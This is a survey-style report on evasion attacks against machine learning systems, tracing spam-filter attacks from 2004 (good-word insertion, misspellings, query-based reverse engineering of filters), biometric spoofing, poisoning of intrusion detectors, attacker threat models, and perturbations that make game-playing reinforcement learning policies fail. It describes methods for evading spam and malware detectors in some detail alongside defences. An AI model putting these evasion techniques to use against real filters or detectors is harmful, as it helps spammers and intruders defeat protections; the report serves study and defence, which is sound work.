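# Evasion attacks on machine learning: from spam filters to reinforcement learning agents

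## Classifiers, policies and what it means to evade them

In an evasion attack, someone alters the input to a trained machine learning system, without changing the system itself, so that it makes the error the attacker wants. A spammer misspells words that a filter counts against an email. A malware author pads a file with harmless content until a detector lets it pass. Such attacks are part of adversarial machine learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces this field back to papers on spam filtering from 2004, ten years before slightly altered images that fooled deep neural networks made the subject famous. Later work applied the same idea to agents, programs that play a game or steer a vehicle by choosing one action after another. Classifiers and agents differ in how much harm an error does and in what happens after it, and these differences shaped much of the later history.

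### Scores, thresholds and errors

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It works on features, which are numbers that describe the input. For text, designers often use a "bag of words", which has one feature for each word on a fixed list. The feature is 1 if the text contains the word and 0 if it does not. For an image, the features can be the pixel values. Either way, the input becomes a list of numbers, the vector x.

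Most classifiers label an input x by computing a continuous score g(x), the discriminant function, and comparing it with a threshold. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which dates from 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) label x as legitimate (−1) when g(x) is below zero and as malicious (+1) otherwise. The inputs where g(x) equals zero form the decision boundary, and an attacker evades the classifier by moving a malicious input across it.

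In the simplest case g is linear:

g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Each feature has a weight w, and b is a constant called the bias. Suppose a filter uses only four words, with weights of +2 for "free", +1.5 for "winner", −2 for "meeting" and −1 for "agenda", and a bias of −1. An email that contains "free" and "winner" scores 2 + 1.5 − 1 = 2.5, so the filter marks it as spam. If the spammer adds "meeting" and "agenda" at the bottom, the score drops to −0.5 and the email gets through with its sales pitch unchanged. When there are more than two classes, a classifier usually computes a score for each and picks the class with the highest score.

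At training time, a learning algorithm adjusts these weights to fit a collection of labelled examples. At test time, the classifier is fixed and labels inputs that were not in that collection. "Test time" can mean either the designer's trial runs or live operation, but an attack "at test time" usually means an attack on a system in use.

A classifier with two classes can make two kinds of error. For a spam filter, a false positive is a legitimate email that it marks as spam, and a false negative is a spam email that it lets through. Moving the threshold makes one error less common and the other more common, and designers choose the threshold based on how much harm each error does. Losing a legitimate email is much worse than letting spam through. A spammer tries to evade the filter by causing false negatives.

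### Why test accuracy says little about security

Designers normally estimate a classifier's accuracy by training it on part of their data and counting its errors on the rest. This estimate assumes stationarity, meaning that the inputs the classifier receives in operation follow the same distribution as the data the designers collected. An attacker deliberately breaks this assumption. An accuracy of 99 per cent means that about one input in a hundred, drawn at random from that distribution, gets the wrong label. Attackers instead search for inputs that the classifier mislabels, and where they can create new ones, a low error rate on the old ones does little to stop them.

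*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017), which first appeared in 2014, showed that classifiers that perform alike without an attack can perform very differently under one. The researchers built eight spam filters from two kinds of linear classifier, the support vector machine and logistic regression, which differ in how training sets the weights. They gave each kind a vocabulary of 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 words, trained the filters on 10,000 emails and tested them on the next 10,000 in time. Without an attack, the filters performed so similarly that a designer could have picked any of them. The researchers then simulated a spammer who knew every weight and could insert or disguise a limited number of words in each spam email, starting with the words of greatest weight. As the number of changed words rose, performance fell at very different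 rates, and the logistic regression filter with 20,000 words held up clearly better than the other seven. All the spam eventually got through every filter, including that one, after between 30 and 50 word changes, depending on the filter.

This was a severe test. Few real spammers know all the weights, and the researchers changed the feature vectors directly instead of rewriting emails, so the figure of 30 to 50 words does not predict what a spammer would need. The comparison between the filters is more useful, because ordinary testing did not reveal the difference between them.

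Their other example of evasion concerns a system that checks both a fingerprint and a face. Faking one of the two can be enough to fool it, though many designers believed that an impostor would have to fake both. At a setting where the system wrongly accepts one impostor in a thousand, Biggio and colleagues replaced the impostor's score on one check with the genuine user's score, as if the impostor had made a perfect replica. The system then accepted 10 per cent of impostors with a faked face and about 70 per cent with a faked fingerprint. The researchers admit that assuming perfect replicas may be too pessimistic, but the one-in-a-thousand rate does not account for impostors who use replicas.

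A better practice is to plot performance against the strength of the attack, for example the number of words the spammer may change. Biggio and Roli call the result a security evaluation curve. At zero strength, the curve shows the ordinary test result. The curves of two classifiers can cross as the attack gets stronger, so the classifier that is more accurate on the ordinary test may be less robust.

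### Evasion, poisoning and the size of a change

A poisoning attack changes the data, rewards or environment from which a system learns, so that it learns the wrong thing. Biggio and colleagues simulated one against a network intrusion detector that builds a model of normal traffic from the packets it collects. The attacker sends harmless packets with the same mix of byte values as the planned intrusions, and the detector learns to treat that mix as normal. Of the two detector settings they compared, the one that did slightly better without an attack did worse than the other once about 1 per cent of the training packets were poisoned. The other hardly changed until the share passed 30 per cent. After successful poisoning, the attacker does not need to disguise the intrusions, whereas an evader has to alter each input.

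Older papers call evasion "exploratory" and poisoning "causative". "Evasion" and "poisoning" are now the usual terms, and Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) use them in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The two kinds of attack can overlap when a system keeps learning while in use, because an input altered to evade it may later become part of its training data. A full description of an attacker must also include their goal and how much they know, but the stage at which they interfere is enough to divide most of the literature.

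A definition of evasion must also limit how much the attacker can change the input. Without a limit, a spammer could trivially pass the filter by replacing the whole advertisement with a birthday greeting, but the message would no longer advertise anything. Researchers therefore require the altered input x′ to stay within a set distance of the original x, written d(x, x′) ≤ d_max, where d_max is called the perturbation budget. Most research uses one of three distances. To see how they differ, suppose an input has three features and the attacker changes them by (3, −4, 0).

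- The l1 distance adds up the sizes of the changes: 3 + 4 + 0 = 7.
- The l2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance: √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5.
- The l-infinity distance (l∞) is the largest single change: 4.

The choice of distance affects how the attacker spreads changes across features. An l∞ budget of 4 lets the attacker change every feature by up to 4, so the best attack is usually dense, making small changes to all of them. An l1 budget limits the sum of the changes, which favours sparse attacks that make large changes to a few features. On images, Biggio and Roli describe the dense attacks as a slight blur and the sparse ones as salt-and-pepper noise. With a bag of words whose features are either 0 or 1, the l1 distance is the number of words changed.

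These numbers are proxies for what the attacker or the victim cares about, such as the effort the attacker spends, or whether the email still reads as an advertisement and the picture still looks the same to a person. How good the proxies are depends on the application. They are convenient because they turn evasion into the well-posed problem of making g(x′) as low as possible without exceeding the budget. When g is smooth, the attacker can use its gradient, the direction in which it changes fastest, to guide the search.

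### A policy that plays Pong

Reinforcement learning uses trial and error to train a system to act, whereas a classifier is trained to label inputs. The video game Pong, in which two players each move a paddle to return a ball, has all the parts of a reinforcement learning problem. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained neural networks to play Pong and six other Atari games with only the screen image as input.

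The program that plays is the agent, and everything outside it is the environment, here the emulator that runs the game. At each time step the environment is in some state s, which consists of the positions and speeds of the ball and paddles, held in the emulator's memory. The agent receives an observation, the image on the screen, rather than the state itself. It then picks an action a, such as moving the paddle up, and the emulator advances the game one step. The agent also receives a reward r, the change in the score, which is +1 when it wins a point, −1 when it loses one, and 0 on most steps. One complete run of the game is an episode.

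A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent picks an action from what it observes. Training searches for a policy that collects a high return, the sum of rewards from the present step onwards. Later rewards usually count for less:

Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a point won 50 steps from now adds about 0.6 to the return. The problem is hard in large part because a reward can arrive thousands of steps after the action that earned it.

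The standard mathematical model for all this is the Markov decision process, which Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning sets out in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. The model consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a set of rewards and a function p(s′, r | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to the next state s′ and the reward r. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that affects them. A single Pong screen is not enough, because a still picture does not show which way the ball is moving. Mnih and colleagues dealt with this by feeding their network the last four frames together, converted to greyscale and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels.

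Observation and state can also differ for ordinary reasons. In *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving*, Demontis, Pintor and colleagues (2021) give the example of a car whose sensors are too imprecise to perceive its surroundings correctly. An attacker can widen the gap on purpose by altering the image on its way to the policy, without changing the environment itself. Many papers call the policy's input the "state", but this report uses "state" for how things are and "observation" for what reaches the agent, because the distinction matters for attacks.

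For each available action, Mnih's network estimates a Q-value, Q*(s, a), the return to expect if the agent takes action a in state s and plays as well as possible from then on. The policy picks the action with the highest Q-value. At any single step, this works like a multi-class classifier picking the label with the highest score, so a method of attack that makes a classifier mislabel a photograph can also make a policy choose the wrong move in Pong. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, give an example in which the policy chose well on the original screen, but missed the ball and lost the point on a slightly altered one.

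The same distances apply here, but they are less intuitive on inputs of this size. Four frames of 84 by 84 pixels make 28,224 numbers, which Huang and colleagues scale to lie between 0 and 1. An l∞ budget of 0.001 lets an attacker change each number by up to a thousandth, which is too little to survive conversion back to ordinary 8-bit colour. Changing every number by that much gives an l2 distance of 0.168 and an l1 distance of about 28. An attacker with an l1 budget of 28 can instead change 28 of the numbers from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which is enough to draw something on the screen.

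A policy resembles a classifier only within a single step, because an agent's action changes its next input. A spam filter's verdict on one email does not affect the next email, whereas in Pong the next screen depends on whether the paddle moves up or down. Mnih and colleagues had to deal with this in training, where a policy that favours moving left fills its training data with scenes from the left-hand side. Under attack, one wrong action can take the agent into situations it rarely met in training, where it may play badly even if the attacker does nothing more.

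Harm also has to be measured over an episode. A spam filter's error rate counts every missed email equally, but a wrong move in Pong can lose a point just before the ball arrives and do no harm while the ball is travelling away, if the paddle has time to come back. The share of actions an attacker changes is therefore a poor measure of the damage, and researchers usually report how far the return falls. Huang and colleagues, for instance, averaged the return over ten runs for each result. Q-values offer some guide to which steps matter, since a mistake can do more harm where the gap between the values of the best and worst actions is wide. But Q-values are defined assuming the best possible play from the next step on, which the agent may not manage if the attacker is still interfering.

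## Spam filters and the first evasion attacks, 2004 to 2006

By 2003, many people filtered their email with programs that learned from past messages which words were typical of spam. Paul Graham, a programmer who had helped to popularise these filters, thought spammers could get past them only by adding more good words or using fewer bad ones. *So Far, So Good* (Graham, 2003) reported that spammers were trying both without much success, as his own filter still caught over 99.7 per cent of spam. Spammers disguised bad words by writing "vi@gra" for "Viagra" or breaking words up with punctuation, which kept the sales pitch readable. They added good words by pasting in text unrelated to the product. Over the next three years, researchers worked out how to find the most useful changes, how many a spammer needs, and how a filter's designer can respond.

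Most of these filters used naive Bayes, a method that compares how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate email. It treats words as if they occurred independently of one another, which is the "naive" part. The evidence from separate words then multiplies, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-odds of spam = log [P(spam) / P(legit)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legit)]

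A word ten times as common in spam as in legitimate email adds log 10, or about 2.3, to the score, and a word ten times as common in legitimate email subtracts the same amount. Naive Bayes is therefore a linear classifier whose weights come from word counts.

In a 2025 keynote, Battista Biggio returned to the history that he and Roli had told in *Wild Patterns*, using an example with both of the spammers' tricks. The email begins "Start 2007 with a bang!" and advertises a share as a portfolio's first winner of the year. The filter has a threshold of zero and assigns weights of +2 to "start", +1 each to "bang", "portfolio", "winner" and "year", −3 to "university" and −4 to "campus".

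- Original message: 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = +6, which is spam.
- With "St4rt", "b4ng" and an added "campus": 1 + 1 + 1 − 4 = −1, which is legitimate.

The filter has no weights for the misspelled words, so they add nothing to the sum, though a person can still read them. The example assumes that the spammer knows "campus" is a good word.

### One filter against another

In 2002, Graham argued that spammers could not know the most innocent words in a person's email, because these are the names of friends and family and the terms used at work, which differ for each recipient. John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the free naive Bayes filter POPFile, noted in *The Spammer's Compendium* (2003) that spammers seemed to be responding to filters like his. He then tested how well such personal words protected his own inbox, and in January 2004 he presented two attacks on POPFile at a spam conference at the Massachusetts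 Institute of Technology.

One attack added random words to a short spam message. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) later reported that only 0.04 per cent of the altered messages got through. The other attack used feedback. Graham-Cumming sent himself the same message 10,000 times with different random words, and each copy contained a "web bug", a remote image that tells the sender when someone has opened the message. He then trained a second Bayesian filter on the words in the copies that had got through. This filter, called "evil" in a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), identified a small set of words that could get the spam past POPFile.

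The words were as personal as Graham had predicted. They included "Berkshire" and "Marriott", and a contributor to *spam classification breaker*, a mailing-list discussion of the talk, guessed that Graham-Cumming had attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at the Marriott. Another contributor suggested that a spammer could skip the 10,000 emails and take words from the target's public web pages and posts. Graham-Cumming (2004) replied that he had tried this and that it worked less well than the feedback attack. Still, about 40 per cent of the uncommon words he found near his email address online were ones his filter associated only with legitimate email.

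Graham-Cumming considered the feedback attack impractical because it took 10,000 messages to learn which words worked on one person's filter, and because blocking remote images stops it. He calls all of this "poisoning", though adding words to get a message delivered is evasion. He also tried an actual poisoning attack, in which he flooded a filter that retrained itself on every message with spam made of random eight-letter words. This diluted the probabilities of all the real spam words. It took 341,700 of these messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spam messages delivered.

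His conclusion about random words did not hold for every filter. He reports that Wittel and Wu, also in 2004, got spam past the filter SpamBayes by adding 100 random words or 50 common English ones, but that neither method worked against CRM-114. Critics objected that the test emails had very little header information, which most Bayesian filters rely on heavily.

### Spam filtering as a game

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modeled this contest as a mathematical game. The spammer gains a fixed amount for each spam email that the filter passes and loses some for each feature changed. The filter's designer gains from correct labels and loses from errors, and loses much more for blocking a legitimate email than for passing spam. One way to solve the game is to find a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only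 their own. Dalvi and colleagues judged this approach generally intractable, because the number of possible classifiers and attacks is enormous, and unrealistic, because it assumes perfect play. They instead studied three moves, in which the designer trains an ordinary naive Bayes filter, the spammer finds the best attack on it, and the designer finds the best reply to that attack.

For the spammer's move, let gap(x) be the amount by which an email's log-odds exceed the threshold. Each possible change to a feature has a cost W and lowers the log-odds by some amount ΔLO. The spammer wants the cheapest set of changes that closes the gap:

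minimise Σ W, subject to Σ ΔLO ≥ gap(x)

Dalvi and colleagues call the resulting email the minimum-cost camouflage of x. If every change in Biggio's example costs the same, the spammer needs only two changes, not the three shown there. Adding "campus" and "university" lowers the score from +6 to −1, and no single change is enough. When costs vary, finding the cheapest set of changes is as hard as the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag. Rounding the log-odds to whole units makes the search manageable, because an algorithm can then find the cheapest way to close each smaller gap in the score and build up to the full gap. If even the cheapest camouflage costs more than a delivered email is worth, the spammer sends the original.

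The designer's reply uses the fact that a legitimate sender does not alter emails to pass the filter. When an email x′ arrives, the adjusted filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam emails that the spammer would have turned into x′:

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over every x whose best disguise is x′

If the spammer would have left x′ unchanged, the filter also adds the probability of x′ itself as spam to the sum. It then compares the total with the probability of x′ as a legitimate email, taking into account how serious each of the two errors is. An email that scores just below the threshold because of one or two very good words becomes suspicious, since a spammer who wants to add as few words as possible stops as soon as the email passes.

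Dalvi and colleagues tested this on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam emails. They let the spammer make up to 20 changes per email, and they tried three penalties for blocking a legitimate email. At the lowest penalty, the ordinary filter missed 94 of the 481 spam emails without an attack. When the spammer added words, the ordinary filter missed all 481 and the adjusted filter missed 93. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms from a dictionary database, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the adjusted filter missed 164.

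The adjusted filter also blocked no legitimate email when the spammer added words, because its formula assumes that spammers disguise any email they can disguise for less than a delivery is worth. If an email looks like spam but could have been disguised for less than that, the formula gives it zero probability of being spam, and the filter passes it. This helps legitimate senders whose emails happen to look like spam, but it would also let through undisguised spam from a careless spammer. The experiments did not test this risk, because the simulated spammer always followed the assumed strategy.

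For that strategy, Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knew all the other's costs and gains. They also assumed that the spammer knew every probability in the naive Bayes model but did not know that the designer would adjust it. They accepted that full knowledge was unlikely in practice but argued that each side could usually make a rough guess. The figure of 93 missed emails therefore applies to a designer who has guessed the attack exactly right.

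They also ran the game for further rounds, in which the spammer trained a new naive Bayes model on the adjusted filter's labels and attacked that model. When the spammer added words, the filter's performance alternated between two levels instead of settling. Words that the spammer used heavily no longer counted as signs of legitimate email in the next model, so the spammer dropped them, and they counted as signs of legitimate email again in the round after.

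### Reverse engineering a filter with queries

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, replace the assumption of full knowledge with the assumption that the spammer has an email account behind the filter, which a real spammer could plausibly have. The spammer sends test messages to the account and sees which ones the filter blocks. Lowd and Meek call each test a membership query and ask how many an attacker needs. They assume that the attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, knows the features, and can construct any combination of them.

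The attacker also has an ideal message xᵃ, the spam email with the best sales pitch, and pays for departing from it:

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

Each aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i. If every aᵢ is 1, the total cost is the l1 distance. Lowd and Meek call a family of classifiers "ACRE learnable", after "adversarial classifier reverse engineering", if some algorithm always finds a lowest-cost message that the classifier passes, using a limited number of queries. That number must grow no faster than a polynomial in the number of features and in the length of a description of the classifier and the two starting messages. A family is ACRE k-learnable if some algorithm with the same query limit always finds a passing message that costs at most k times the minimum. Neither definition requires the attacker to learn the whole decision boundary.

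For a linear classifier whose features can take any numerical value, the attack goes as follows.

1. Start from the blocked message and change its features one at a time to match the passed one. At some point the label flips, and the last feature changed must have a weight other than zero. Call it f.
2. Halve the interval between f's two values repeatedly until the message lies almost on the decision boundary. Multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same positive number changes no labels, so the attacker can set the size of f's weight to 1.
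3. Move f by one unit, to a point where the message passes by a known amount. Then change each other feature in turn, first in growing steps and then by halving, until the label flips. A feature that has to move by 4 units has a quarter of f's weight.
4. Return to the ideal message and change only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, until the message passes.

Changing a single feature is enough because both the score and the cost are linear. The feature that lowers the score most per unit of cost is therefore at least as good as any combination of features. The attack comes within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum cost, for any ε the attacker chooses, and the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

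This does not work on an email filter that only records whether each word is present, because the attacker cannot change a feature by a fraction. Lowd and Meek proved that with such Boolean features, even deciding whether a feature can ever affect the label is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. A word with a tiny weight matters only if some combination of the other words brings the score almost exactly to the threshold, and such a combination can be very hard to find.

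A spammer can find a good disguise without solving that problem. If every word change counts equally, a simpler procedure finds a message with at most twice the minimum number of changes. It starts from the legitimate message, which usually differs from the ideal spam in many words. It undoes any difference that the message doesn't need to pass the filter, and replaces any two differences with a single new one if the message still passes. It stops when neither step is possible. If a passing message with fewer than half as many changes existed, its most useful change would help more than the two least useful changes in the current message combined, so the procedure could still make a replacement. Researchers later developed query attacks on classifiers with a convex region for one class, and on deep networks.

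To test the procedure, Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users, with almost 290,000 features. One filter used naive Bayes and the other maximum entropy, which for two classes is the same as logistic regression. They set the thresholds so that each filter blocked 10 per cent of legitimate email, a high rate that they attributed partly to users' labelling mistakes. Choosing from a list of 23,000 English words, the simulated spammer typically needed 23 changes to get a message past naive Bayes and 10 to get one past maximum entropy. The number of changes was within 17 per cent of the minimum in half the runs and within 50 per cent in all of them. These figures exclude the 16 per cent of naive Bayes runs and 28 per cent of maximum entropy runs in which the attack failed at its first step.

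Disguising a single message took a median of 261,000 queries, each a test email, against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy. With a list of only the 1,000 most common words, the medians dropped to 25,000 and 10,000, but each message needed a few more changes.

### Good words that work for any message

A spammer would do better to learn a list of words that can disguise any spam. This works against a linear filter because a given word lowers the score by the same amount in every email. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, also 2005) estimated how many words from such a list would get half of the currently blocked spam past the same two types of filter.

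Lowd and Meek first tried passive attacks, in which the spammer gets no feedback from the filter. Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because so many spammers had already used them. Common English words lowered the spam score, but the spammer needed about 850 to 2,100 of them. Words that are common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better, and a spammer can find them by comparing public collections of text. The best collection against naive Bayes was Reuters news articles, from which 112 words were enough. The best against maximum entropy was Usenet, a network of online discussion groups, from which 149 words were enough. A spammer without feedback would not know which collection to use, and the Reuters list needed 735 words against maximum entropy.

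In the active attacks, the spammer first finds a message that the filter barely blocks, then adds dictionary words to it one at a time. Any word that gets the message through is a good word. A more thorough version also ranks the good words by adding each one with a known bad word and checking which outweighs the other. The table shows the number of added words needed to get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of queries in brackets.

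| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Passive, most effective word list | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Active, first good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Active, best good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Without an attack, the maximum entropy filter missed 31 per cent less spam than naive Bayes, but it was much easier to evade with queries. It gave some words very large weights. Adding the single most effective word provided 63 per cent of the reduction in spam score needed to get a typical blocked message through, compared with 13 per cent for naive Bayes. When Lowd and Meek retrained the maximum entropy filter with a stronger penalty on large weights, the attacks needed 60 to 100 per cent more words, but it was still easier to evade than naive Bayes.

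Sending 60,000 queries is worthwhile if the list then gets ten million emails through, but not if the filter protects 1,000 accounts. The more modest active attack needs only a few thousand queries, and the spammer can test many words in parallel.

Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. In a preliminary test, they added good words to the spam in half of their test emails, gave these emails extra weight in the training data and retrained the filters. Before retraining, the active attacks had reduced the amount of spam the filters blocked by between 63 and almost 100 per cent. Afterwards, both filters blocked about as much of the altered spam as they had originally blocked of ordinary spam. This defence depends on designers retraining filters faster than spammers can find new words.

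### Training against missing words

Retraining responds to an attack that has already happened. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, instead prepared the classifier in advance for the other trick, hiding bad words. Misspelling a word has the same effect as deleting it, because the filter no longer recognizes it. They therefore trained the classifier to work even when the most useful features are deleted from its input. Because they prepared for the worst case, they did not need to predict which features would disappear. They had failing sensors and dead camera pixels in mind as well as spammers.

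They started from the linear support vector machine, which picks weights that classify the training examples correctly by a margin while staying small. For an example x with label y (+1 or −1), the margin is y(w·x), where w·x is the linear score without the bias. An adversary who can delete K features does the most damage by removing the K that contribute most to the margin. If s is the total contribution of those features, training minimises

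½‖w‖² + C Σ [1 − y(w·x) + s]₊

The sum runs over the training examples. The bracket with the plus sign equals its contents when they are positive and zero otherwise, so it penalises any example whose margin would fall below 1 after the worst deletion. The constant C sets how much these penalties matter compared with keeping the weights small.

This favors classifiers that spread their weight across words. In Biggio's example, the five bad words contribute 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and deleting the two that contribute most leaves 3 of the original 6. If each word contributed 1.2, the total would still be 6, but deleting any two would leave 3.6. Like what researchers later called adversarial training, the method computes the worst change to each example while choosing the weights.

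Globerson and Roweis compared their method with an ordinary support vector machine on pairs of similar handwritten digits, such as 4 and 9, after training on 50 images of each digit. When they deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels in the test images, their classifier's error rate rose more slowly than the support vector machine's. They ran similar tests on two collections of email, training on 50 messages from each. On one, their method did better even with nothing deleted. On the other, which came from one researcher's mailbox, it did better until about 20 of the 185 terms were missing. Beyond that point, both methods did no better than always guessing the more common class.

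These tests were easier than the problem the method was designed for. The researchers deleted features at random and chose K using held-out examples with the same number of deletions, so the results do not show how well the classifier would hold up against a spammer who knew its weights. The method also took so much computation that it was feasible for only about a thousand examples with a thousand features, far below the 290,000 features in Lowd and Meek's filters.

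All of these attacks and defences depended on a linear score. In a nonlinear classifier, a word can raise the spam score of one email and lower that of another, so there may be no fixed list of good words to learn, and the weight that a line search measures at one point may be wrong elsewhere. Dalvi and colleagues left other classifiers, including support vector machines and decision trees, to future work. Kernel classifiers get nonlinear boundaries by comparing whole inputs with one another, so deleting a feature changes every comparison. For this reason, Globerson and Roweis could not see how to extend their method to them.

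Lowd and Meek gave one example of a nonlinear rule that defeats their kind of attack, a filter that passes exactly two messages and blocks everything else. An attacker who knows only the message that is less useful to them can find the other only by luck or by trying every possible message. Nobody could use such a filter for email, and the example did not show whether nonlinear classifiers in practical use would be any harder to evade.

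## Describing the attacker: goal, knowledge and capability, 2006 to 2013

The early attacks on spam filters are hard to compare because each one assumed a different spammer. Graham-Cumming's spammer learned from web bugs, the one in Dalvi and colleagues' game knew every probability in the filter, and Lowd and Meek's had an email account to test messages on. Researchers studying network intrusions and fingerprint readers made other assumptions. From 2006 onwards, several groups developed a common way to state these assumptions as a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

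### A taxonomy of attacks

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, a paper from 2006, proposed a taxonomy that classifies attacks on three axes.

- Influence: a causative attack is a poisoning attack, and may alter test data as well as training data. An exploratory attack, such as evasion, leaves the training data alone.
- Security violation: an integrity violation gets malicious inputs accepted as legitimate. An availability violation causes so many errors that legitimate users can no longer rely on the system.
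- Specificity: a targeted attack concerns one input or a few, such as a particular email. An indiscriminate attack concerns any input of a kind, such as all spam. Attacks can also fall between these extremes.

Later versions of the taxonomy add privacy violations, in which the attacker extracts confidential information, such as a user's stored fingerprint data. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) also discussed how the application limits what an attacker can do.

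The influence and violation axes together give four main kinds of attack on a spam filter or intrusion detector.

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative | Harmless packets teach a detector that the byte values of planned intrusions are normal | Spam full of ordinary words teaches a filter to block legitimate email |
| Exploratory | Added good words get a spam email past a trained filter | Harmless but odd packets set off so many alarms that administrators stop responding |

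In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues carried out causative availability attacks on the filter SpamBayes. They reported that an attacker who controlled 1 per cent of the training messages could make the filter useless. They also reported a targeted attack that stopped a victim from receiving specific emails. The false-alarm example in the table is hypothetical. In *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) considered exploratory availability attacks possible in some applications but of no interest at the time.

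Evasion is normally an exploratory integrity attack. It is indiscriminate when a spammer wants any spam to get through, and targeted when an impostor wants a fingerprint reader to accept them as one particular user.

Papers on image recognition often use "targeted" in another sense, for an attack that aims for a specific wrong label, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog, rather than any wrong label. Biggio and Roli treat this as a separate property, error specificity, which can be "specific" or "generic". The distinction did not matter in early work on spam, where there were only two classes and therefore only one possible wrong label.

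### From categories to a threat model

The taxonomy describes the kind of attack but not its strength. Laskov and Kloft suggested in 2009 that researchers write the attacker's goal as an objective function, a quantity the attacker tries to maximise. In their comparison of eight spam filters, Biggio and colleagues combined this idea with the taxonomy and added lists of what the attacker knows and can do.

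A spammer's goal might be to maximise the share of spam that the filter passes. For a single email, Biggio and colleagues express this goal as minimising the score g(x′) within the perturbation budget. Earlier work by Dalvi and colleagues, and by Lowd and Meek, looked instead for the smallest change that gets an email past the threshold. The designer can easily stop an email that only just passes by making the threshold slightly stricter. In the earlier example of a four-word filter, adding the two good words left the spam at −0.5, so a threshold of −1 would catch it. With three changes, the lowest score the spammer can reach is −3, by disguising "free" and "winner" and adding "meeting".

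The list for knowledge covers the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the trained parameters, and feedback from the classifier, such as its labels for test messages. The list for capability covers whether the attacker can alter training or test data, whether they can change the proportions of the classes, how many examples of each class they control, and which features they can change and by how much.

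The application limits how an attacker can change features. Correlated features cannot change independently, and a malicious input has to keep working. For example, a malware author can add instructions that never run but cannot delete the ones that do the damage. Biggio and colleagues filled in the lists as follows for their three experiments.

| System | Goal | Knowledge | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
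| Spam filter | Get as much spam through as possible | The features, the type of classifier, every weight and the threshold | Add or disguise a limited number of words in each spam email |
| Fingerprint and face check | Pass as one chosen user | The user's identity and which two traits the system checks | Fake one trait perfectly |
| Intrusion detector | Get as many intrusions through as possible | The features and the type of classifier | Inject up to half of the training packets, with any feature values |

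Once the designer has specified the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, finding the best attack becomes an optimisation problem. For the spam filter, the best attack changes the words with the greatest weight first, until the budget runs out. For the intrusion detector, an attacker can make the harmless packets by shuffling the bytes of a real intrusion, which keeps the byte counts the same but stops the code from working.

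### Perfect, limited and zero knowledge

Biggio and Roli condense the attacker's knowledge into four components:

θ = (D, X, f, w)

D is the training data, X the set of features, f the learning algorithm together with the function it minimises, and w the trained parameters. A hat over a letter means the attacker has only an estimate of that quantity. The attacker uses feedback to improve the estimates, so feedback is not a separate component.

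| Case | What the attacker has | What the attacker estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge (white-box) | (D, X, f, w) | Nothing |
| Limited knowledge (grey-box), surrogate data | (D̂, X, f, ŵ) | Training data and parameters |
| Limited knowledge (grey-box), surrogate learner | (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ) | Also the learning algorithm |
| Zero knowledge (black-box) | (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ) | Everything |

An attacker with limited knowledge collects data from a source similar to the designer's, such as a public email archive, and may label it by querying the target classifier. They train a surrogate model on this data, develop an attack against it, and try the attack on the target. An attacker who knows the target's algorithm may still use a different one for the surrogate if the target's is too hard to optimise against.

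"Zero knowledge" is an exaggeration, as Biggio and Roli point out, because the attacker always has some idea of X and D, even without the exact features or examples. Their example is a malware detector that runs each program and monitors its behaviour. An attacker who inserts code that never runs will not affect such a detector and will learn nothing from its answers. The attacker therefore has to know, or find out, whether the detector examines a program's code or its behaviour. Similarly, anyone who attacks an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels, and that a network that distinguishes between animals must have learned from pictures of animals.

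The boundary between black-box and grey-box attacks varies between papers, which matters when comparing attacks. Biggio and Roli count Lowd and Meek's query attack among the pioneering black-box attacks, but Lowd and Meek assumed that the spammer knew the features, which would make the attack grey-box in the table.

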